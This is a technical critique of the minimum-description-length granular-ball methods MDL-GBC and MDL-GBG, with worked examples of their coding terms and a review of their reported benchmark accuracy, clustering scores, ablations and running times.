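H depends on the shares of points in the two pieces, as in MDL-GBG. The extra logarithms account for the search, with ln n for the position of the cut and ln |D| for the choice among |D| directions.

MDL-GBC looks for cuts along up to four directions: the direction in which the points vary most, the single feature with the largest variance, the direction from the nearest points of other classes to the ball's centre, and the direction from the ball's most exposed points to its safest ones. Along each direction, the program sorts the points and tries every cut that leaves both sides large enough.

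To form the core and boundary, the program sorts the points by δ(x) instead. It puts the points farthest from other classes in the core and the nearest in the boundary, and it tries every admissible size.

The third candidate serves a different purpose in each method. MDL-GBG uses it to remove points that are far from their own centre, whatever lies beyond them. It describes these points with a uniform shell and later tries to place them one by one in stable balls. MDL-GBC uses it to separate points that are close to another class, even if they sit in the middle of the ball. These points form a new ball with its own Gaussian, and MDL-GBC may divide that ball again.

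That second ball can cover the core as well as the boundary. If other classes surround a class on all sides, the exposed points form a ring. The mean of a ring is in its middle, so the "boundary" ball has about the same centre and radius as the ball it came from, and its Gaussian also covers the core. Only further cuts turn the ring into small balls along the edge.

MDL-GBC keeps a ball unless one of the other two candidates is shorter by more than a tiny numerical tolerance. In that case, it applies the shorter of the two and puts both resulting pieces back in the queue. It treats a ball with fewer than twice the minimum number of points as stable without comparing the candidates, and it stops when the queue is empty.

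### Forty points on a line

Suppose a class makes up half the training data and has 40 points with one feature. Twenty lie around 0.2 and twenty around 0.8, and each group has a variance of 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that the other class is too far away to matter and that the program considers one direction. The variance of all 40 points together is 0.0025 + 0.3² = 0.0925. The lengths are:

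| Part of the description | One ball (nats) | Two balls (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, given the fitted Gaussians | 9.1 | −63.1 |
| Means and variances | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Class | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Membership | – | 27.7 |
| Choice of cut | – | 3.7 |
| Total | 13.5 | −24.3 |

Splitting shortens the description by 37.8 nats, so MDL-GBC makes the split. The narrower Gaussians shorten the encoding of the positions by 72 nats, and everything else about the split adds 34.

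If a single Gaussian group of 40 points with a variance of 0.01 replaces the two groups, describing it with one ball takes −31.0 nats. Cutting the ball at the mean leaves two halves with variances of about 0.0036 and raises the total to −16.8 nats, an increase of 14. Cutting off only the three points at one end raises it less, to about −23 nats. Both cuts lengthen the description, so the program keeps the ball.

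A message cannot have a negative length. The negative numbers arise because the positions are continuous, so the formula uses a probability density instead of a probability. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a density of about 8 at its peak, and −ln 8 is −2.1. To send the positions, the sender would round them, say to the nearest 0.001. The probability of a rounded value is about 0.001 times the density, which adds 6.9 nats per point, or 276 for all 40. The two totals become 290 and 252, both positive and still 37.8 apart. Xian and colleagues make this argument for MDL-GBG, where the precision term cancels because all three candidates describe the same points.

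The cancellation requires the rounding step to be much smaller than the spread of every ball, and yes-or-no features violate this. Suppose a feature is 0 for 20 points and 1 for the other 20. After a split that separates them, the variance on each side is zero, and the program replaces it with a tiny number to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. MDL-GBG uses 10⁻¹², which makes the two-ball description 525 nats shorter on this feature alone. But a sender could transmit all 40 values in 27.7 nats, so the true saving can't be larger than that. On data like the zoo animals, where almost every feature is yes or no, such false savings could easily decide the splits.

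### The cost of saying which point goes where

Group membership adds the most to the description length when the 40 points are split. It takes n ln 2 nats for two equal groups, so it doubles when the number of points doubles. A decision tree would need only 3.7 nats to state one of 39 cuts, because the receiver already has the inputs. MDL-GBC encodes the inputs themselves, so the message has to state which Gaussian each point uses before the receiver can decode its position.

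As a result, more data do not make every real division worthwhile. Splitting two equal groups with standard deviation s whose centres are a distance g apart saves (n/2) · ln(1 + g²/(4s²)) nats on the positions. For large n the logarithmic costs hardly matter, and the split pays if this exceeds n ln 2, which requires

g > √12 · s ≈ 3.5s.

This assumes each group keeps its full spread, but a cut through the middle trims the tails where the groups overlap, which lowers the figure to about 3. A histogram of two equal Gaussian groups shows two peaks once the gap exceeds two standard deviations, so the method will keep some double-peaked classes as one ball even with a million points.

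With several features, the opposite mistake is possible, because MDL-GBC models the variance of each feature but not the correlations between them. Suppose a single Gaussian group has two equally spread features with correlation κ. Cutting it at the mean, across its long axis, multiplies each variance by (1.363 − 0.637κ)/2. The saving on positions exceeds n ln 2 when this factor is below one half, which means κ is above about 0.57. A large enough class with two moderately correlated features will therefore be split even though it has only one group.

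MDL-GBG is stricter about shape, since it allows just one variance for all features. By the same calculation, it will eventually halve a single two-feature cloud that is about twice as long as it is wide. Xian and colleagues list both restrictions among their methods' limitations. A third paper, *Minimum Description Length based Granular-Ball Tree Regularization for Spectral Clustering* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), allows each region either a round description or one concentrated around a direction. Its method also penalises a cut for separating points that are among each other's nearest neighbours.

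These extra pieces are a kind of misspecification that gets worse with more data. Someone who sees two balls may conclude that the class has two subgroups, when the program has used two upright ovals to approximate one slanted one.

### Bringing in the other class

In the 40-point example, the split happened with no other class nearby, so every input between 0.1 and 0.9 would get the same answer with one ball or two. As with the two clumps of approved applicants, the split describes where the points lie and doesn't affect the decision.

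Now put the points of the other class at 0.5. The single ball has its centre there and a radius of 0.4. Taking each of the 40 points to be 0.3 away from the other class, the boundary risk is

1 / (1 + (0.3/0.4)²) = 0.64.

The intrusion penalty is −40 · ln 0.36 = 40.9 nats. The other class is at the centre, so ω = 1 and the margin penalty is 40 · ln 2 = 27.7 nats. After the split, each ball has a radius of 0.1 and a risk of 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1. The two intrusion penalties add up to 4.2 nats, and the margin penalties are zero because no ball contains the other class.

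The split saves a further 64 nats this way. The totals are now 82.1 nats for one ball and −20.1 for two. Dividing the points evenly into a core and a boundary would take about 109 nats. The core would contain the outer points of both groups and the boundary would contain the inner ones, so each piece would still have points on both sides of the other class. The separation term works as intended here, since one ball around both groups would poorly describe where this class ends.

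### Which terms could a receiver use?

One can check each term of MDL-GBC by asking what a receiver would learn from it.

The Gaussian term passes, apart from the problem with constant features. The code length for the fitted parameters also passes, though the half-log rule leaves out a constant and gives only 1.1 nats for the mean and variance together in a ball of three points.

The class term is partly redundant, because the receiver needs to know the class only once but MDL-GBC adds −ln π_c for every ball. Each split therefore adds an unnecessary 0.7 nats for a class with a prior of 1/2, and 4.6 nats for a class with 1% of the data. As a result, rare classes need slightly stronger evidence for a split, although the coding doesn't require it.

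Xian and colleagues justify the next two terms separately, with n · H encoding the membership and ln n + ln |D| encoding the cut that produced it. But a receiver that knows which points belong to which ball doesn't need the cut or its direction. About ln n nats are still needed to encode how many points each ball has, because the receiver can't decode the membership without that number. Only ln |D|, at most 1.4 nats, is unnecessary.

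In an exact count, the sender would state the sizes and then name one of the C(40,20) possible memberships, which takes 25.6 nats instead of 27.7. With this change and only one class term, the two-ball description of the 40 points comes to about −27 nats, compared with −24.3 under the published formula. These corrections matter only if the decision is close.

MDL-GBG contains a larger error, in the opposite direction. Its third candidate's code length includes ln n nats for the number of residuals but nothing to identify which points they are. Xian and colleagues reason that the number is enough because the points are sorted by distance from the centre, but the receiver doesn't have the points yet and so can't sort them. Under the coding used for the two-ball candidate, identifying two residuals among 40 points takes 7.9 nats and identifying ten takes 22.5, whereas the formula adds 3.7 in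 both cases. If the formula used 7.9 nats for the two strays, setting them apart would still win, but by 2 nats instead of 6. With more residuals, the comparison is noticeably biased towards setting points apart.

The shell's β is also a free choice. Doubling the outer radius multiplies the enclosed volume by 2^d, which adds about 7 nats for each residual when there are ten features. Any fixed β gives a usable code for points in the shell, but setting β = 2 is a decision about how readily the method should set points apart, much like the choice of precision q in tree pruning.

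The separation term fails the test completely. It doesn't help a receiver reconstruct the points of class c, and it isn't the code length of a model either, because it depends on where the points of both classes lie and grows with n. It only pads the message with useless nats. Padding a valid message never violates the Kraft inequality, but the three candidates have different amounts of padding, and the one with the least gets an advantage unrelated to how well it compresses the data. In the example with the other class at 0.5, padding accounts for 64 of the 102 nats by which the split wins.

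The padding also tends to favour splitting. The risk ρ depends on δ(x)/r. A cut leaves δ(x) unchanged, since the other class has not moved, but usually shrinks r, so the penalty falls even if the cut does nothing to separate the classes.

Suppose 40 points form a row along the first feature, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a radius of 0.2, and hardly vary in the second. The other class forms a parallel row 0.15 away, so a straight line between the rows separates the classes. Without the separation term, halving the row lengthens the description by 17 or 18 nats. But the cut reduces the radius to 0.12, and the separation term drops from 49.8 nats to 19.8, so MDL-GBC halves the row. The cut is at right angles to the boundary and doesn't help to distinguish the classes.

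Closeness to other classes could be part of a real code if the receiver already had those classes' points. The sender could then use a distribution that makes positions near those points less probable, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Positions far from the other classes would get shorter codewords to balance the longer ones nearby. MDL-GBC leaves out the rescaling.

Encoding the labels instead, as the tree and rule-list codes do, would leave each of the parallel rows whole.

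### From balls to a prediction

MDL-GBC classifies a new input x by comparing code lengths for whole classes. For each ball B it first computes

E(x, B) = ½ · Σ_j [(x_j − μ_j)²/v_j + ln(2πv_j)] − ln(1 − ρ̄) + ln(1 + max(0, ‖x − μ‖ − r)/r),

where μ is the centre of the ball. The three parts are the length of x under the ball's Gaussian, a penalty for balls that are close to other classes, and a penalty if x lies outside the ball. The balls of a class then combine into one score,

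S_c(x) = −ln π_c − ln Σ_k w_k · e^(−E(x, B_k)),

in which w_k is the share of the class's points that ball k holds. The class with the lowest score wins. A class with many balls gets no unfair advantage, because the shares add up to one.

This formula uses different variances from those that decided the splits, because for prediction each v_j must be at least r²/d and no smaller than two other floors estimated from the training data. With a single feature, the first floor is r², which is never smaller than the fitted variance because no point is farther than r from the centre. In the 40-point example, the prediction uses 0.01 for each ball instead of 0.0025, which doubles the standard deviation. Wider Gaussians are sensible for new points, which may fall a little outside the training points. But the change in variances makes the consistency between building the balls and using them only approximate,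 and Xian and colleagues present that consistency as the main advantage of their method.

A new input at 0.35 is halfway between the group at 0.2 and the other class at 0.5. If the other class has one ball, the floor also sets that ball's radius to 0.1, and its boundary risk is near zero, then the first class scores 1.64 and the other class 0.84, so the input goes to the other class. Most of the difference is ln 2 = 0.69, because the first class has only half its points in the nearby ball. The rest is that ball's boundary penalty. The boundary between the classes is at about 0.33.

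The far ball at 0.8 contributes almost nothing to this result, so the two nearby balls are enough to explain the prediction. Where several balls of a class overlap, a prediction may depend on all of them, so no single ball explains it completely. Xian and colleagues also note that the scores need not be proper probabilities. A difference of 0.8 nats therefore shows which class wins but does not give the odds.

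These balls describe how the classes are laid out in the training data. If a black box supplied the labels, whoever chose the queries would determine the positions of the points. Most of the message describes positions, so many of the splits would reflect that choice.

### One scale for three decisions

Despite these faults, comparing description lengths has advantages over using a purity threshold. Older methods use separate rules to decide whether to split a ball, adjust its radius and handle overlaps or uncertain points, and these rules have no common scale. MDL-GBG and MDL-GBC treat keeping, halving and partly refining a region as alternative descriptions of the same points. They can choose a partial refinement over a split because its description is 6 nats shorter, while a purity threshold provides no way to compare the two.

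A common scale doesn't remove the need for choices. The two papers call their methods non-parametric, meaning that the user has no threshold to tune for each dataset. Xian and colleagues still had to choose the minimum ball size, the factor β, the variance floors and the equal weight on the separation term, and they fixed these settings for all users. This prevents a user from adjusting them until the balls look right.

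Other people can also check each term in the sum. For the two groups of 20, narrower Gaussians shortened the description by 72 nats, and the split added 34, mostly to record membership. Anyone who doubts the separation term can subtract it and compare again. Without it, splitting the two groups still saves 37.8 nats, and the row of 40 points stays whole.

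## How well the granular-ball methods performed (2026)

The 40-point examples show how the two methods decide, but not whether the resulting balls are good. The designers judged MDL-GBC by how accurately it classifies new examples, and MDL-GBG by how useful its balls are as a first step in clustering. Both evaluations compare results with true labels and do not measure fidelity to a black box.

### MDL-GBC and seven other classifiers

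The tests of MDL-GBC used 18 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that many researchers use for such tests. The datasets range from 24 to 245,057 examples. In ten-fold cross-validation, each tenth of a dataset serves in turn as test data for a classifier trained on the other nine tenths.

Four of the seven methods compared with MDL-GBC are standard: XGBoost (which builds many decision trees, each correcting the ones before), a support vector machine (SVM), nearest neighbours and CART. The other three, GBTSVM, ScOrGBC and SGBSkNN, use granular balls. The standard methods ran with default settings and the granular-ball methods with recommended ones, so nobody tuned them to individual datasets. That is fair to MDL-GBC, which has no settings to tune, but someone choosing a classifier can tune an SVM, which often improves its results.

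MDL-GBC had the highest mean accuracy, at 0.9309, compared with 0.9291 for the SVM and 0.9255 for XGBoost. These small leads depend on one or two datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | MDL-GBC | XGBoost | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses | 24 | 3 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Libras | 360 | 90 | 81.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 96.7% | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Australian | 690 | 14 | 84.9% | 87.3% | 84.6% |
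| OptDigits | 5,620 | 64 | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| ISOLET | 7,797 | 617 | 91.0% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

The gap between MDL-GBC and the SVM on Lenses is one or two examples. Without that dataset, the SVM would have the higher mean, 0.935 against 0.933. Without Lenses and Libras, MDL-GBC and XGBoost would both average 0.940. MDL-GBC was more accurate than the SVM on nine of the 18 datasets and less accurate on the other nine. It was more accurate than XGBoost on ten, less accurate on seven and tied on one.

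MDL-GBC's clearest loss is on ISOLET, a set of recordings of spoken letters. It misclassified 9.0% of them, compared with 3.4% for the SVM. This may be because MDL-GBC's Gaussians don't model correlations between features, and many of the 617 features describing each recording are probably correlated.

MDL-GBC was the most accurate method, or tied for most accurate, on five datasets, none with more than 360 examples. On each of the seven datasets with more than 1,000 examples, another method was more accurate, usually by less than one percentage point. Chance affects results most on small datasets, and even on Libras, where MDL-GBC did best, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points across the ten test sets.

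Accuracy can also be high when a classifier never finds one of the classes, so the designers report macro-F1, the equally weighted average of each class's F1 score. MDL-GBC again had the highest mean (0.888, against 0.886 for XGBoost and 0.868 for the SVM). But on the Balance Scale data its accuracy was 90% and its macro-F1 only 0.63, as would happen if it almost never recognized the smallest of the three classes. The SVM's scores were nearly the same, so the problem isn't specific to MDL. GBTSVM had a higher macro-F1 on this dataset (0.73) but a lower accuracy (81%).

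### How large a lead in rank has to be

A mean over datasets gives a lot of weight to the few where methods differ widely. Ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks avoids this. MDL-GBC's designers report such ranks, but they don't test whether the differences could be due to chance. For MDL-GBG, Xian and colleagues do, using the Friedman test (which asks whether the methods' average ranks differ at all) followed by the Nemenyi test. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least

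q · √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

apart, where k is the number of methods and N the number of datasets. For eight methods and a 5% risk of error, q is 3.031. With 18 datasets the formula gives 2.47, and since the test of MDL-GBC also had eight methods and 18 datasets, the same figure applies to it. MDL-GBC's average rank for accuracy was 2.69:

| Rival | Mean accuracy | Average rank | MDL-GBC's lead in rank | At least 2.47? |
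|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.926 | 3.00 | 0.31 | no |
| SVM | 0.929 | 3.03 | 0.33 | no |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 4.31 | 1.61 | no |
| SGBSkNN | 0.853 | 4.53 | 1.83 | no |
| GBTSVM | 0.861 | 5.83 | 3.14 | yes |
| CART | 0.889 | 5.94 | 3.25 | yes |
| ScOrGBC | 0.858 | 6.67 | 3.97 | yes |

SGBSkNN ran out of memory on the largest dataset. Its mean leaves that dataset out, and its rank counts it as last there.

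The Nemenyi test is strict because it corrects for comparisons between every pair of methods. Correcting only for the seven comparisons that involve MDL-GBC lowers the required lead to 2.20 but changes none of the conclusions. The pattern is the same for macro-F1.

A lead below the significance threshold may still be real. If MDL-GBC's lead over nearest neighbours stayed at 1.61, about 43 datasets would be enough to make it significant. Its lead over XGBoost, at 0.31, would need about 1,200. For practical purposes, MDL-GBC, XGBoost and the SVM tied.

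For someone who wants an explanation, CART is the most interesting comparison, because a person can read its tree. MDL-GBC was 4.2 percentage points more accurate on average. However, the designers used scikit-learn, where CART by default grows a tree without pruning it. A pruned tree, perhaps with the MDL pruning that Mehta and colleagues published in 1995, would have been a better comparison. It would also have been smaller, which matters because adding hundreds of regions to gain accuracy doesn't make an explanation better.

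### Balls as a first step in clustering

MDL-GBG produces balls, which a second program has to group into clusters. Xian and colleagues used agglomerative clustering (AC), which repeatedly merges the closest groups, and k-means++, which is k-means with carefully chosen starting points. They gave both programs the true number of classes. For each of 20 UCI datasets, they compared the clusters with the true classes using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well the two groupings agree on which pairs of points belong together. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

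They ran AC and k-means++ directly on the points as well, along with four recent clustering methods. The ranks below come from ordering the published ARI scores on the 18 datasets that every method completed:

| Method | Mean ARI | Datasets completed | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL-GBG, then AC | 0.508 | 20 | 2.89 |
| MDL-GBG, then k-means++ | 0.490 | 20 | 2.94 |
| WGBC | 0.354 | 20 | 3.83 |
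| MDMSC | 0.411 | 18 | 4.28 |
| GBSC | 0.364 | 18 | 4.78 |
| k-means++ alone | 0.331 | 20 | 4.83 |
| AC alone | 0.269 | 18 | 6.00 |
| GBCT | 0.194 | 20 | 6.44 |

MDL-GBG with AC has a much larger lead over the other methods than MDL-GBC does, at least in the means. By the 2.47 threshold, though, it is significantly better than just two of them, AC alone and GBCT. It beat AC alone on 16 of the 18 datasets.

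The baseline scores may be too low. On the Wine data, k-means++ alone has an ARI of 0.36. K-means usually scores about that on the unscaled features, because one of them has values in the hundreds and outweighs the others. It normally scores above 0.8 when every feature is scaled from 0 to 1. Xian and colleagues state that they gave the same rescaled data to all methods, so it is unclear why the score is so low. If the baselines did run on unscaled data, scaling would explain some of the apparent benefit of the balls. MDL-GBG's code is public, so anyone could check this quickly.

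The result also depends heavily on the second program. On Shuttle, the same balls gave an ARI of 0.57 with AC and 0.18 with k-means++. On a dataset of telephone customers, AC did no better than chance (−0.02), while k-means++ reached 0.37. AC's clusters still matched the true classes for 83% of those customers, because most belong to one class. These large differences make it hard to judge how good the balls themselves are.

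### Setting points apart and putting them back

Xian and colleagues ran an ablation on MDL-GBG with AC, removing parts of the method to see how much worse it performed. When they removed the third candidate, which keeps a core and sets the outlying points apart, mean ARI fell from 0.508 to 0.466. When they kept that candidate but removed the later step that returns outlying points to nearby balls, mean ARI fell to 0.342.

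So setting points apart is worse than never doing so, unless the program later puts many of them back. This may be because the third candidate's code leaves out some bits, so setting points apart appears to take fewer bits than it does. The program may therefore set too many points apart, which would make returning them very important. A corrected code might set fewer apart, but nobody has tried it.

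The ablation also reports an average of 866 balls per dataset, or about one for every 41 points, since the 20 datasets contain about 716,000 points in total. The datasets have six classes on average. MDL-GBG begins with roughly √n balls, which would average about 113 over these datasets, so the MDL comparisons multiply the number almost eightfold. This is still a useful reduction for clustering, because the second program has to group 866 balls instead of about 36,000 points. But 866 balls are far too many for a description that a person is meant to read. The largest datasets raise the average considerably, though, and a reader interested in one point needs only the ball that contains it.

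MDL-GBG's results depend on β, the factor that sets the outer radius of the shell around a core, although its designers call the method non-parametric. Raising β from 2.00 to 2.25 lowered ARI from 0.609 to 0.534. The starting ARI of 0.609 differs from 0.508, so this test evidently covered a different selection of datasets. The drop of 0.075 is larger than the 0.042 that the third candidate contributes in the ablation.

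The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in β. With ten features, raising β from 2.00 to 2.25 roughly triples the shell's volume, which adds about 1.2 nats for each outlying point. That must be enough to reverse many decisions. Xian and colleagues used β = 2 in their main experiments, but the theory gives no reason to prefer 2 to 2.25, and someone who had started with 2.25 would have published noticeably worse results.

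### Running time

Comparing several descriptions of every region takes time. The designers' figures for MDL-GBC, in seconds, are averages over groups of datasets:

| Examples in the dataset | MDL-GBC | XGBoost | SVM | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 32 | 14 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| More than 10,000 | 2,546 | 0.43 | 17 | 0.12 |

On the largest datasets, MDL-GBC took 42 minutes on average, almost 6,000 times as long as XGBoost. Much of this time goes to calculating radii. The program can update means and variances quickly as it moves a cut along a line of points, but it recalculates the radius of each candidate ball from scratch, so the time for one ball grows with the square of the number of points in it.

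MDL-GBG is even slower. On the three datasets with more than 50,000 points, it took an average of 27,834 seconds, or nearly eight hours, compared with 1.6 seconds for k-means++. It finished on all three, while MDMSC, GBSC and AC on its own ran out of memory on the two largest.

These times would matter for explaining a black box, where one can collect any number of labelled points. Evaluating ten times as many queries in a region would take roughly a hundred times as long. The explainer would have to work with a limited sample or use the faster approximations that the designers propose for future work.

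### The comparison that is missing

MDL-GBC's designers attribute its advantage over the other granular-ball methods to its treatment of boundaries and its MDL decision rule, not just to its use of balls. Their experiment can't establish this, because MDL-GBC differs from GBTSVM, ScOrGBC and SGBSkNN both in how it forms balls and in how it uses them to classify. Any of these differences could explain the results.

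The MDL-GBC paper reports no ablation and no ball counts. An ablation would be especially informative for the separation term, which gives a receiver no usable information and can cause needless splits. The term may still improve accuracy, since prediction also has a boundary penalty. Running the program with and without the term on the 18 datasets would show whether it helps and how many balls it adds.

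Neither paper tests whether MDL chooses better than a simpler criterion would, which is the more basic question. The ablation of MDL-GBG removes parts of the method, but MDL still chooses among the remaining candidates. A direct test would keep the three candidates and the prediction rule and change only the criterion for choosing between candidates, for example to BIC or the likelihood of held-out points. A test of purity as the criterion would have to begin with all the classes in one ball, since MDL-GBC's balls are pure from the start.

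MDL-GBC describes each class by several Gaussians and adds up their weighted contributions, much as an ordinary Gaussian mixture does. A natural comparison would be the older method of fitting one mixture per class and choosing the number of Gaussians by BIC. If that did as well on the 18 datasets, the recursive splitting would need some other justification, such as a record of decisions that people find useful. The designers tested neither the older method nor the usefulness of the record. They argue that the method is interpretable because of its form, but they didn't ask anyone to read the balls or the bit totals.

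### Since May 2026

No independent group appears to have replicated either method by early December 2026. The one follow-up based on MDL comes from the same group. In it, Xian and colleagues extend the idea to irregularly shaped clusters by using a tree of balls to build the graph for spectral clustering, which links similar points and then cuts the graph into clusters.

Other new granular-ball methods still use different splitting rules. Lian and colleagues use their Fisher criterion. *QGB-WkNN* (2026), a classifier from September, keeps the preset purity threshold and divides a group by class when the group's purity is below it.

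A clustering method from the same month, *Granular-Ball Quantum Clustering for Resource-Efficient and Robust Learning* (2026), starts with about √n balls and calculates how much each would gain from a split. It then keeps splitting any ball whose gain exceeds 1% of the largest gain among the starting balls. Because this threshold is relative, the ball with the largest gain always passes if that gain is positive, so the method splits at least one ball even if none should be split, whereas an MDL test can leave every ball unsplit.

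This method cuts each ball across the direction in which its central 90% of points vary most, and MDL-GBG's two-ball candidate uses nearly the same direction. Replacing only the 1% rule with an MDL test could therefore show which criterion gives better clusters and how many balls each one needs.
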